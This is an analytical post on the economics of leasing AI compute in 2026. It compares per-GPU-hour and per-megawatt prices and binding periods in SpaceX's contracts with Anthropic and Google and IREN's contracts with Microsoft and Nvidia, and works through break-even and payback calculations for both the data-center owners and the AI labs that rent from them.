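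The chips probably explain most of the difference. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs included all of Colossus 1, where many are H100s and H200s. The other 105,000 or so were in Colossus 2, where Anthropic's computing chief, Tom Brown, said it was adding GB200s, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion per year*. SpaceX hasn't disclosed which GPUs Google gets, but Google ordered 110,000, and SpaceX's filings list one group of 110,000 GB200s and another of 110,000 GB300s.

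Suppose Anthropic paid Google's price for its newer GPUs. The rest of its June fee would then have to cover the 220,000 at Colossus 1:

(325,000 × $5.27 − 105,000 × $11.46) ÷ 220,000 = $2.32 per GPU-hour

H100s on one-year contracts cost $2.40 per GPU-hour in April 2026, so older chips alone could explain the whole gap. But Colossus 1 also has H200s and some Blackwell GPUs, which should have cost more than $2.32.

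Market prices suggest another answer, that Anthropic paid roughly the market rate for all its GPUs and Google paid 70% above it. On Ornn's index for September 7, a B200 cost $6.75 an hour. If Anthropic paid that for its newer GPUs, it paid $4.56 for the others, which was also Ornn's price for an H200 that day. September prices are an imperfect guide to contracts signed in May and June, but by both calculations, Anthropic's low average is mostly a result of its older chips.

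Google had reasons to pay a high price. It told The Next Web that it wanted "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent product for businesses, had grown faster than it expected. It planned to spend more than $180 billion on capital investment in 2026, so it could afford to overpay for a few months while its own data centers caught up. It also negotiated the right to terminate after a one-month grace period if SpaceX didn't supply the GPUs by September 30, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) Alternatively, Google could accept the GPUs that were ready and pay a proportionally lower fee.

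The gap is narrower per megawatt because older GPUs draw less power, so more of them fit in each megawatt. Anthropic's June capacity needed about 616 IT megawatts and Google's needs about 289, based on Epoch AI's figure of 340 IT megawatts for Colossus 1 and IREN's figure of 380 GPUs per IT megawatt for the newer chips. Anthropic paid about $24 million per IT megawatt-year for that capacity, and Google pays about $38 million, or 1.6 times as much. The bank HSBC estimates a range of $22 million to $50 million for these contracts.

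*Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's contract was still in place in late November and that Musk said Google, too, wanted more capacity. SpaceX benefits when investors believe its customers want to expand, so a signed amendment would be much better evidence than Musk's remarks.

### The contract worth $13.3 billion a year

In September 2026, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a conference that the company had just signed another hosting contract. The contract pays SpaceX $1.11 billion a month starting December 1, or about $13.3 billion a year, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). Johnsen didn't name the customer.

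The unnamed customer may be Anthropic, despite that headline. SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years, and 36 months at $1.11 billion a month comes to $40.0 billion. Adding the $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion that Anthropic's June terms were worth gives $83.7 billion to $86.2 billion, a range that includes the $84.5 billion ceiling in Anthropic's late-September draft. Anthropic also expected to reach its full fee in December, when the unnamed customer starts paying.

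The evidence for this connection is circumstantial, and neither company has confirmed it. If the connection is real, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month already includes the $1.11 billion, and SpaceX's computing contracts, including those with Google and Reflection AI, pay it $50 billion a year. Counting the two amounts separately raises the total to $63 billion. The lower figure is safer until SpaceX names the customer.

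### How much SpaceX can count on

The headline total of a contract is usually the monthly fee multiplied by every month of the stated term. The guaranteed part is smaller:

Guaranteed fees = monthly fee × months until the customer's earliest exit

At signing, Google's contract had a headline value of $30.4 billion (33 months at $920 million). Google can't leave before the end of March 2027, so SpaceX could count on six months at the full fee, or $5.5 billion (about 18% of the headline value), plus the reduced fees over the summer. Anthropic's June terms guaranteed at most six months, or $7.5 billion, about a sixth of that contract's total.

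Reflection AI's contract works the same way. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, values it at about $6.3 billion and says it can be ended on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Those three months ended in September, so SpaceX can now rely on only the next 90 days of fees, though Reflection AI may stay longer.

The next table shows what was left of each contract on December 1, 2026. It leaves out the unnamed customer.

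| Customer | Fees if it stays for the full term | Guaranteed fees | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $107bn–$112bn | $12.4bn–$18.6bn | Early April and end of May 2027 |
| Google | $28.5bn | $3.7bn | End of March 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $5.6bn | $0.45bn | 90 days after notice |
| Total | $141bn–$146bn | $17bn–$23bn | |

Between 11% and 16% of the remaining money is guaranteed. Anthropic's range is wide because the split of its $3.1 billion between the two agreements isn't public. SpaceX has four guaranteed months if nearly all of it falls under the agreement that can end in April, and six if nearly all falls under the other. If the initial periods run to the last day of January and March, rather than the first, SpaceX gets another $3.1 billion. The full-term figure assumes that Anthropic had already paid $8 billion to $14 billion, based on Customer B's third-quarter spending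 and the likely fees before and after that quarter.

After the initial period, the right to exit protects each side from a change in the market for only about three months, which makes the fixed fee closer to a quarterly price than to a three-year one. SpaceX can give notice and ask for more if GPU rents rise, and Anthropic can do the same and ask for less if they fall.

Many other contracts don't have this exit, but their totals can still be misleading. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays only as they deliver that capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895.4 billion in total, mostly on computing, but about $213.8 billion of that is cancelable or depends on conditions such as a supplier raising the money to build.

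### Contracts that bind for years

Microsoft's contract with IREN has the lowest unit price and the firmest commitment of those compared. Microsoft's standard purchasing terms allow it to cancel an order with or without cause, but the IREN agreement excludes that clause. IREN can therefore treat nearly all of the $9.7 billion as income, provided it delivers. Microsoft also pays about a third of the GPU cost, roughly $1.9 billion, in advance.

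IREN's newer customers pay far more. In August 2026, the company reported that its recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million per IT megawatt-year and that it was discussing others at about $25 million. If those customers use GB300s at the same density as Microsoft, they pay $6.01 to $7.51 per GPU-hour. They also prepay more, 45% to 55% of the GPU cost.

Nvidia also has a five-year contract with IREN, worth about $3.4 billion, for roughly 60 megawatts to use in its own AI research. Based on IREN's figures, these appear to be facility megawatts, so Cape Fear Advisors converts the price to $18.2 million to $18.7 million per IT megawatt-year. That is nearly double Microsoft's rate for a commitment of the same length.

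But Nvidia also supplies IREN's GPUs, and alongside the contract it received rights over up to 30 million IREN shares, valued at $793.4 million. Subtracting that value from the contract would lower the price to about $14 million. IREN granted the rights in connection with the supply of GPUs, so their full value probably shouldn't count as a discount on computing. The true price is somewhere between $14 million and the unadjusted price, still well above Microsoft's.

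OpenAI signed larger contracts in 2025. It reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts. That would be $13.3 million per megawatt-year, close to Nscale's average, though the 4.5 gigawatts could mean either IT or facility power. OpenAI also agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion, and Amazon $38 billion over seven years. These are the original terms, which the companies may have changed since, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI pays or owes at the end of 2026.

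### Do shorter commitments really cost more?

In the contracts above, the price falls as the commitment gets longer, from about $40 million a megawatt-year for a few months to $9.7 million for five years. But the owners signed them at different times, with different customers and for different chips, and don't all measure power the same way.

The next table shows prices per facility megawatt and per IT megawatt, using IREN's ratio of 1.6 to 1. CoreWeave's price appears twice because the company measures it against the power "required to service clusters", which could mean facility power or IT power. The SpaceX figures are the estimates above.

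| Contract | Binding period | Per IT megawatt-year | Per facility megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, if it counts facility power | 3–6 months | $64m | $40m |
| CoreWeave, if it counts IT power | 3–6 months | $40m | $25m |
| SpaceX–Google | Six months at full fee | $38m | $24m |
| SpaceX–Anthropic, June terms | About six months | $24m | $15m |
| IREN, three-year contracts | Three years | Over $20m | Over $12.5m |
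| IREN–Nvidia | Five years | $18.2m–$18.7m | $11.4m–$11.7m |
| IREN–Microsoft | Five years | $9.7m | $6.1m |

The order is the same whichever way megawatts are counted, and CoreWeave's short contracts pay at least four times as much per megawatt as Microsoft does. But the choice of megawatt can distort the size of a gap. For example, comparing CoreWeave's $40 million with Microsoft's $6.1 million gives a ratio of 6.6, when the real one might be 4.1.

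Prices also vary widely among contracts of similar length. Google and Anthropic have similar exit terms but quite different prices, as do Nvidia and Microsoft. The difference between Nvidia's five-year price and IREN's three-year minimum is small by comparison. If length were the main influence on price, prices would differ more between lengths than within them.

SpaceX's contracts have stated terms similar to those of IREN's three-year contracts in the table, and Anthropic's June price looks ordinary beside them. But SpaceX's binding periods are closer to those of CoreWeave's short contracts, which make the same price look cheap.

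IREN's own contracts allow a closer test, because the owner is the same. Its three-year customers pay at least $10.3 million more per IT megawatt-year than Microsoft. Four known differences account for much of that:

| Difference from the Microsoft contract | Effect per IT megawatt-year |
|---|---|
| Market rents rose after Microsoft signed | +$4.0m |
| IREN has three years, not five, to recover the cost of the servers | +$4.0m |
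| IREN's money costs more when its customers have weaker credit | +$0.6m |
| The customers pay more in advance | −$0.4m |
| Total | +$8.2m |

The estimate of the market effect assumes that IREN's prices rose as much as those of one-year H100 contracts, which rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026. This probably overstates the effect, because prices for longer contracts have risen less than prices for short ones. The estimate of the effect of a shorter contract is based on the cost estimate for IREN's cluster. To recover $29.0 million spent on servers and earn a 10% return, an owner needs $7.65 million a year over five years or $11.66 million a year over three. The owner needs the higher amount only if it expects the servers to be worth nothing after three years, so the estimate for a shorter contract is probably too high as well.

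IREN pays about two percentage points more to borrow for customers without an investment-grade rating, but raising the cost of capital from 10% to 12% adds only $0.6 million a year per megawatt. That figure covers the higher cost of capital but not the risk that a customer stops paying. The prepayment figure assumes that IREN credits the advance evenly against later fees.

These effects can only be added roughly, because market rents and an owner's costs partly explain the same price. But of the four, only the time IREN has to recover its costs follows directly from the length of the contract, and it is worth at most $4.0 million. The risk that customers default and any difference in chips would have to explain much of the rest.

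In July 2026, a GB300 rented for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract. At IREN's GPU density, those prices come to $22.5 million and $13.3 million a year per IT megawatt. The one-year customer paid 1.7 times as much, partly for flexibility and partly because owners expected rents to fall.

CoreWeave's three-year A100 renewal is an exception, since the company told investors that the renewal's terms were "in line with typical 1-year terms". During a shortage, the customer evidently preferred a secure supply to a discount.

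## When the owner breaks even

If the GPUs are worth nothing when Microsoft's contract ends, IREN will do little better than break even, so it must make most of its profit from the machines afterwards. Google pays SpaceX enough to cover the cost of a new cluster in about 14 months, but Google can leave after six months. Both owners need good rent after these contracts end, though SpaceX can withstand a much larger drop in rent.

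### The formula

The break-even fee is the lowest fee at which the owner recovers all its costs, including the cost of capital:

*F* = *O* + (*G* − *R* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*) ÷ *A*(*r*, *T*) + *B* ÷ *A*(*r*, *N*)

*A*(*r*, *n*) = (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ *r*

- *F* is the yearly fee.
- *O* is the yearly running cost: electricity, staff, repairs and insurance.
- *G* is the price of the GPUs with their servers and network.
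- *R* is the residual value, meaning what that hardware is worth to the owner when the contract ends.
- *B* is the cost of the building with its power and cooling.
- *r* is the yearly cost of capital.
- *T* is the length of the contract in years, and *N* is the life of the building.
- *A*(*r*, *n*) is the annuity factor, the present value of $1 a year for *n* years.

At 7.1%, the annuity factor is 4.09 for five years and 10.51 for 20. Dividing a capital cost by the annuity factor gives the same result as multiplying it by the capital recovery factor in the earlier cost estimate.

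The owner can subtract the GPUs' residual value from their price because the customer doesn't have to pay for value that remains after the contract ends. The owner has to discount that value first, since it won't have the money for *T* years. The building is counted separately because it should outlast several generations of GPUs, and one customer shouldn't have to pay for all of it.

### IREN and Microsoft, per megawatt

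For each IT megawatt, IREN spends $29.0 million on hardware and about $15.0 million on the data center. It forecasts running costs of 15% of revenue, or $1.46 million a year. The next table is based on a 7.1% cost of capital, payments from Microsoft at the end of each year, and no residual value for the GPUs.

| Yearly cost per IT megawatt | Building recovered in five years | Building spread over 20 years |
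|---|---|---|
| GPUs, servers and network | $7.09m | $7.09m |
| Building, power and cooling | $3.67m | $1.43m |
| Running costs | $1.46m | $1.46m |
| Break-even fee | $12.22m | $9.97m |

Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million a year per megawatt. That isn't enough to recover the full capital cost of $44 million per megawatt in five years, which would take $10.8 million a year before electricity. Spreading the building's cost over 20 years lowers the annual capital cost to $8.5 million and leaves about $1.2 million for running costs. That is $0.27 million less than IREN needs to break even, a shortfall of about $55 million a year across all 200 megawatts.

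Cape Fear Advisors use a simpler test, dividing the build cost by five. IREN's figure of $43 million and Bank of America's figure of $57 million give a range of $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. Microsoft's fee falls inside that range, so they conclude that the five-year price roughly equals the cost of the build. Leaving out the cost of capital makes their result too low, but charging the entire building to one customer makes it too high.

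Assuming year-end payments slightly overstates IREN's break-even fee. If the fees arrive halfway through each year on average, the break-even fee falls by almost $0.3 million, which closes the gap. But IREN also pays for the building and some of the GPUs months before Microsoft starts paying for them, which offsets part of that reduction.

### What the prepayment is worth

Microsoft's prepayment helps IREN more than the timing of the regular fees does. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), Microsoft pays 20% of the value of each batch of capacity before its delivery date. IREN credits that money against the fees due after the 24th month.

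For one megawatt, 20% of the five-year total is $9.7 million, or one year's fee. If IREN spreads the credit evenly over the last three years, Microsoft pays $9.7 million at the start, $9.7 million in each of the first two years, and $6.47 million in each of the last three. The total doesn't change, but IREN can use $9.7 million interest-free for several years.

The credits IREN gives back have a present value of $7.38 million, so the prepayment is worth $2.32 million to it, or $0.57 million a year. The prepayment lowers the break-even fee from $9.97 million to $9.42 million, which puts IREN slightly above break-even.

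The next table adds GPU residual values of 20% and 40% of the purchase price, and a 9% cost of capital, the rate IREN pays to borrow for customers with weaker credit.

| GPU value after five years | 7.1%, no prepayment | 7.1%, with prepayment | 9%, no prepayment | 9%, with prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.97m | $9.42m | $10.55m | $9.82m |
| 20% of cost | $8.97m | $8.47m | $9.58m | $8.92m |
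| 40% of cost | $7.96m | $7.52m | $8.62m | $8.02m |

Each extra 20% of residual value lowers the break-even fee by about $1 million a year, while raising the cost of capital to 9% adds $0.4 million to $0.7 million. IREN makes money in every case where the GPUs keep a fifth of their value. If they keep none, it makes money only with both the prepayment and the cheaper capital.

The 7.1% column makes the deal look better than it is, because 7.1% is roughly what IREN pays its lenders, and its shareholders will want more. If the GPUs end up worthless, the whole project returns about 8.4% a year with the prepayment included. That would satisfy a lender but probably not IREN's shareholders.

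### Checking IREN's own forecast

IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, forecast a higher return on the November 2025 call transcribed in MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025). He expected a return in the low double digits before any borrowing if the GPUs were worth nothing at the end, and in the high teens if they kept 20% of their value.

After paying IREN's internal data center rent of $1.56 million and the running costs, the GPU business keeps about $6.69 million per megawatt-year from Microsoft's fee, before the prepayment credits. If the money arrives halfway through each year on average, the return on the GPUs alone, which cost $29.0 million, is about 11%, or 19% if they keep a fifth of their value.

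So the public figures support Lewis's forecast if he counted the prepayment. Without it, the 11% would be about 6%. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, borrowing raises the forecast return to shareholders to between 25% and 30%, but only by giving them a smaller stake in the same cluster and more of the risk.

### The building after Microsoft leaves

Spreading the building's cost over 20 years makes the contract look much better, but Microsoft has agreed to pay for only five of those years. At the end of the contract, IREN will still have to recover $12.9 million of the original $15.0 million per megawatt. The break-even fee of $9.42 million assumes that later customers will pay all of that remainder.

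The next table shows the yearly surplus or loss per IT megawatt if the building turns out to be worth only half that amount. It includes the prepayment and uses a 7.1% cost of capital.

| GPU value after five years | Building worth $12.9m | Building worth $6.5m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.29m | −$0.83m |
| 20% of cost | $1.30m | $0.18m |
| 40% of cost | $2.31m | $1.19m |

A half-empty data center would therefore hurt IREN slightly more than losing a fifth of the GPUs' value. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, argued on the call that the company could keep the old GPUs running, as owners have done with A100s, install new ones, or rent the halls to a tenant that brings its own.

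He also pointed out that ordinary landlords take a similar risk. If a data center's first-year rent is 7% or 8% of its cost, he said, the landlord will struggle to recover its shareholders' money within a 15-year lease. IREN's internal rent starts at 10.4% of the building's cost, which looks better, but no customer has committed to paying it after the first five years.

A late start could also use up the surplus. The Energy Mag reported that by August 2026, IREN had handed over Horizon 1 and was commissioning Horizon 2, with the other two due by the end of the year. Each month that a finished megawatt waits for Microsoft's approval costs IREN about $0.2 million in financing, even after the prepayment. That is most of the $0.29 million IREN would otherwise gain from that megawatt in a year.

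If IREN misses an agreed delivery date and doesn't fix the problem in time, Microsoft can terminate the contract. That would once have been a disaster for IREN, but in the market of late 2026, the company might have earned more by renting the same GPUs to someone else.

### IREN's more expensive contracts

Under a five-year contract, Nvidia pays IREN $18.2 million to $18.7 million per IT megawatt per year, nearly twice Microsoft's fee. Some of that difference reflects higher costs. Cape Fear Advisors found that IREN is buying $1.6 billion of Dell systems for the Nvidia contract, which comes to about $43 million per IT megawatt if Nvidia's 60 megawatts are facility power.

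With the same building and running costs as for Microsoft, the break-even fee per megawatt is $13.4 million a year at a 7.1% cost of capital and $14.2 million at 9%. IREN would earn at least $4 million a year more than break-even on each megawatt, even if the GPUs were worthless after five years. The total fees are 2.13 times the hardware cost, compared with 1.67 times for Microsoft. These ratios don't depend on how anyone counts megawatts.

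That profit disappears if the share rights Nvidia received were entirely a discount, because the fee is then only about $14 million, close to break-even.

IREN's three-year customers pay more than $20 million a year. At a 9% cost of capital, IREN would need $14.6 million a year to break even in three years if the hardware costs $29.0 million, or $20.1 million a year if it costs $43 million. By the end of the third year, IREN has therefore either made a comfortable profit or just recovered its costs, and in both cases it still owns three-year-old GPUs. Large prepayments improve the result further.

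### How quickly SpaceX gets its money back

The break-even formula is harder to apply to SpaceX, because its customers may leave long before the GPUs wear out. Payback time, which is how long the fees take to cover the original spending, is more useful here:

Payback time = cost to build ÷ (yearly fee − yearly running costs)

The payback period leaves out the cost of capital and everything that happens after the owner recovers its money, but it can be compared directly with the lease's binding period.

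Each customer's fee per GPU is:

- Anthropic, June 2026 terms: $1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 325,000 = $46,154 a year
- Google: $920 million × 12 ÷ 110,000 = $100,364 a year

SpaceX hasn't disclosed what either group of GPUs cost, so the next table converts five possible costs per IT megawatt to costs per GPU. Anthropic's mix of older and newer chips needs about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 2.63 for Google's. Running costs per megawatt are the same as IREN's, or about $2,800 a year for each of Anthropic's GPUs and $3,800 for each of Google's.

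| Source of the cost | Cost per IT megawatt | Anthropic: cost per GPU | Anthropic: payback | Google: cost per GPU | Google: payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Colossus | $37.9m | $72,000 | 20 months | $100,000 | 12 months |
| SpaceX's spending, second quarter of 2026 | $39.5m | $75,000 | 21 months | $104,000 | 13 months |
| IREN's build for Microsoft | $44.0m | $83,000 | 23 months | $116,000 | 14 months |
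| Bank of America, AI-focused sites | $57.0m | $108,000 | 30 months | $150,000 | 19 months |
| Huang | $80.0m | $152,000 | 42 months | $211,000 | 26 months |

The second row comes from an August earnings call, in which SpaceX (2026) reported spending $15.8 billion on AI computing in a quarter when its capacity grew from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts. That is $39.5 million for each new megawatt. Some of the money must have gone on equipment for later quarters, and SpaceX had paid for some of the new capacity earlier. Still, the result is close to Epoch's estimate and is based on the company's own spending. Huang's figure is the least suitable for Anthropic's June capacity, much of which was H100s and H200s.

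All of these payback times are longer than the binding periods. At IREN's cost, six months of Google's full fee recovers 42% of the spending after running costs, and six months of Anthropic's recovers 26%. To break even, SpaceX needs its customers to stay longer or has to find new ones.

### Is the payback really less than a year?

On the same call, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company was recovering its new spending on computing in less than a year. He compared that spending to an ordinary cost of sales because it turns into revenue quickly. As an example, he cited $6.7 billion of new contracts covering six months from October 2026.

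At a cost of $39.5 million a megawatt, the owner needs a fee of about $41 million per IT megawatt-year to break even in one year. Google pays slightly less than that, at $38 million. CoreWeave's shortest contracts pay about $40 million, or $64 million if CoreWeave counts facility power rather than IT power. Johnsen also said that each new agreement had better terms than the last, so a one-year payback is plausible for SpaceX's newest deals.

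But when he made the claim, those new contracts ran for only six months. If SpaceX earned back its spending at the rate he described, it would have recovered a little over half by the time they ended. Recovering the rest in "less than a year" depends on someone paying a similar price in the second six months.

Elon Musk's guess for the next generation of chips is less impressive. He told analysts that SpaceX might earn $30 to $50 for each watt of Vera Rubin, or $30 million to $50 million a megawatt. If that is a yearly figure and each megawatt costs Huang's $50 million, payback takes between 12 and 20 months. To break even sooner at those rates, SpaceX would have to build for less than $50 million a megawatt.

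SpaceX's accounts are only rough evidence of whether its leases pay off, because its AI revenue also includes Grok and the coding company Cursor. The AI business had a $1.3 billion operating loss in the second quarter of 2026, but a $1.1 billion profit before depreciation and some other costs. In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and SpaceX had its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

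### If the customer leaves early

An owner can adjust for the risk of an early exit by lowering the fee it expects to collect:

Expected fee = signed fee × (1 − chance the customer has left × share of the fee lost afterwards)

The share of the signed fee that the owner should expect to lose is the chance that the customer leaves multiplied by the share lost if it does. The chance is an average over the years in which the owner has to recover its costs, and the share lost includes any months when the GPUs have no customer. If a customer has a 50% chance of leaving and would be replaced immediately by one paying 40% less, the owner should expect to collect 80% of the signed fee.

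If an owner has costs like IREN's and a 9% cost of capital, and its GPUs are worthless after five years, it breaks even at a fee of $10.55 million per IT megawatt-year. SpaceX could lose an average of 72% of Google's fee over those five years and still break even, or 57% of Anthropic's fee under the June terms. At its lower cost of capital, IREN could lose only 3% of Microsoft's fee. IREN could accept such a low fee because Microsoft can't leave early without cause.

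In the harshest case, Google leaves after six months. To break even, a new GB300 cluster would then have to earn a steady $1.98 per GPU-hour for the next four and a half years, compared with Google's $11.46. If the cluster sat empty for six months before the next customer arrived, the required rent would rise to $2.25. If the new rent fell by 25% a year instead of staying steady, it would have to start at about $3.16, less than half the rental price of a B200 on either of the main indices in early December 2026.

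That safety margin depends heavily on the cost of the cluster. If the cluster costs $80 million, as Huang estimates, and all the extra cost is in the hardware, the next rent would have to average $5.07. In July, customers on six-year contracts were paying only about $4.00 for a GB300.

Both customers will probably leave eventually, since Google wanted only stopgap capacity and Anthropic plans to move to cheaper long-term computing. Cape Fear Advisors says in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Anthropic has arranged up to two gigawatts of capacity on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027.

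Anthropic can start to leave SpaceX in April and May, possibly before the AMD capacity is ready. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to use only $4.3 billion of its cancelable or conditional commitments by the end of September 2027. If the AMD capacity is late, Anthropic could easily stay with SpaceX through the summer.

SpaceX's own reporting also leaves room for early exits. Its order backlog was $47.5 billion at the end of June, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That figure covers rockets and satellites as well as computing, yet it is much less than the roughly $75 billion headline value of the Anthropic and Google contracts.

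### Clusters the owner has already built

All of these calculations are for an owner deciding whether to build a cluster to lease out. SpaceX built Colossus 1 to train its own models and had already spent the money before Anthropic became a potential customer. That spending is sunk, meaning SpaceX can't get it back whatever it decides, so the cost shouldn't affect its decision to lease.

For an existing cluster, leasing pays if the fee is higher than what the owner gives up. That is the value of the best other use of the machines, plus any running costs that only the lease would cause. The lowest acceptable fee can vary enormously:

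- If the GPUs would otherwise sit idle, the owner gains from any fee above their running costs, or about $0.44 an hour for a GB300.
- If another customer would take them, the fee has to match what that customer would pay.
- If the owner needs them for its own models, the fee has to cover what it would cost to get the same computing elsewhere.

Under Anthropic's June terms, SpaceX earned about $14 billion a year more than it would have by leaving all 325,000 GPUs switched off. Compared with renting them out at the market rate, it may have gained almost nothing, since Anthropic seems to have paid roughly that rate for its mix of chips. SpaceX's real gain was probably between the two, because few other customers could have taken so many GPUs at once without a discount.

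If SpaceX could have rented the GPUs in Google's contract to others for $6.75 an hour, the B200 price in September, Google's fee would bring in $4.5 billion a year more than that rent. At the early-December price of $8.92, the gain shrinks to $2.4 billion. If market rents rose above $11.46, SpaceX would do better to give notice and find another customer.

The GPUs' value to SpaceX itself is harder to know. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed its first deal with Anthropic, according to the prospectus that Willison quoted. Musk has said that SpaceX "might need it back", and he was later looking to rent GB300s from other companies, so SpaceX can't treat its own GPUs as idle. But he also expects Grok's training to use only about 10% of SpaceX's computing power, so the company clearly has enough machines for training alone.

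A fee of $46,154 a year can therefore be good for an old cluster but poor for a new one. Anthropic's fee for the older GPUs at Colossus 1 works out at between $2.32 and $4.56 an hour, depending on how much of the total went to the newer ones. Using Epoch's figure of $12.9 billion for the cost of the site, payback would take between 19 months and more than three years. Those terms, with a six-month commitment, would not justify building a cluster of four-year-old chips, but SpaceX already had the cluster.

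It's less obvious which test suits Google's contract. Cape Fear Advisors argues that SpaceX still had to install the GPUs when it signed, because otherwise it would have charged the full fee from July instead of October and collected another $2.76 billion. But a customer moving in gradually might also negotiate a reduced fee. The contract has to cover the GPUs' full cost if SpaceX bought them for Google, but not if SpaceX had already ordered them for Grok and couldn't cancel, because then their cost was sunk even before they arrived.

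Most of what SpaceX builds from now on has to pass the full test. It told investors it would have more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and probably closer to 10 than 5 by the end of 2027. With only a tenth of that going to training Grok, the company will need customers for most of the rest, or far more people using its own models.

### Where the optimists and pessimists disagree

People disagree about whether owners will profit because they disagree about what a GB300 will rent for in 2031, when Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN ends. Most people on both sides could agree on nearly every number in the contract.

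The prices customers were paying in July 2026 imply a one-year rent of about $2.00 an hour in the sixth year. If the rent kept falling by 22% a year after that, the GPUs would still cover their running costs and their share of the building for another four years. The profit from those years would be worth about $17,600 per GPU at the end of the contract. That is a residual value of 23%, and it would give IREN a surplus of almost $1.5 million a year per megawatt, or $290 million across the project.

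If the shortage ends and the sixth-year rent is $1.00, the GPUs earn a small profit for one year, and after that their rent doesn't cover the cost of their space. Their residual value is about 1%. IREN's surplus falls to $0.36 million a year per megawatt, and the company keeps that only if someone else wants the building.

Optimists can point to the A100s that CoreWeave has rented out until they are nine years old. HSBC's estimate, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year also suggests that many owners charge far more than their costs. Pessimists' best evidence is that rents fell by about a fifth a year until a sudden shortage in late 2025, and that owners are now building as fast as they can to end the shortage. For IREN, $2.00 looks like a reasonable central guess, but $1.00 is well within the possible range.

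Owners that build at late-2026 prices may need a higher rent than IREN does. A six-year customer paying $4.00 an hour brings in $13.3 million per IT megawatt-year. At a 9% cost of capital, that covers a $57 million cluster even if the GPUs are worthless after six years. If the cluster costs $65 million, the GPUs have to keep about 14% of their value. If it costs $80 million, they have to keep half, which would take another shortage in the 2030s unless the extra money buys much better chips.

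## When the AI lab breaks even

Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, down from $2.08 the quarter before. With that margin, it can afford some very expensive GPUs, but not if all of its computing is that expensive. Building its own capacity or signing longer leases is cheaper when it can wait. But those commitments add up to about $900 billion in future payments, while many of its customers can leave at short notice.

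Instead of signing a long lease, a lab could do without the GPUs, build its own cluster, or rent for a shorter time and renew.

### Rent or do without

GPUs that serve customers are worth renting if:

Revenue per GPU-hour sold × share of hours sold > fee per GPU-hour + other serving costs

The fee covers electricity and repairs, but the lab has other serving costs, such as customer support, payment processing and the engineers who keep the service running. Suppose these costs add $1 for every hour the lab rents. The next table shows how much each hour sold has to bring in at the two prices SpaceX's customers agreed to in mid-2026.

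| Share of hours sold | Anthropic's June price, $5.27 | Google's price, $11.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.97 | $13.84 |
| 70% | $8.96 | $17.80 |
| 50% | $12.54 | $24.92 |
| 30% | $20.90 | $41.53 |

A lab that pays $5.27 an hour but sells only 30% of its hours must charge more for each hour sold to break even than a lab that pays $11.46 and sells 70%. Selling a high share is hard because demand varies during the day, and the lab pays the same fee when demand is low. In spring 2026, Anthropic made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' allowances, according to Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. That moved some demand to quieter hours. A lab can also use idle GPUs for research.

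Labs don't publish their revenue per GPU-hour, but Parekh relays an estimate for a site in Louisiana where Anthropic will use Google's TPUs. If all 245 megawatts of the site's usable computing served customers, it could bring in about $1.3 billion a month. Leasing the chips from a cloud company at long-term rates would cost about $200 million a month. That is about $64 million of revenue and $10 million of rent per megawatt each year.

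At the density of IREN's cluster, $64 million per megawatt is about $19 per rented GPU-hour. A lab paying Google's price could lose 35% of that revenue and still cover its fee and the extra $1. Anthropic's older GPUs draw less power, so the same revenue per megawatt is about $13.80 per GPU-hour. At its June price, Anthropic could lose 55% of that revenue and still cover the same costs. Its real margin was probably smaller, because older GPUs also do less work per megawatt.

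These numbers depend on customers being ready to use the extra capacity as soon as it opens, as they were in 2026. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for coding and office work, surprised the company and left it scrambling for cloud deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

A lab that is short of compute can also lose more than the sales it turns away. Alderson points out that Anthropic was rationing its users while Google and OpenAI were competing for them. A customer who leaves may pay a rival growing bills for several years. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

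### Why research needs a different test

A GPU earns nothing while it trains a model. The model might bring in billions of dollars later, or a rival might overtake it before it is released. Many research hours go to experiments that never become products but help the lab avoid a more expensive mistake. Nobody can put a dollar value on an hour of this work, so the lab can't compare that value with the lease fee.

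Research takes up most of Anthropic's computing. The company expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on serving customers, Parekh notes. Kahn puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. Total computing expense was $8.9 billion, which leaves up to $6.5 billion for everything else, or 2.7 times as much. (Kahn gives a research figure of $9.7 billion, but that is more than the total, so it probably includes other costs such as salaries.)

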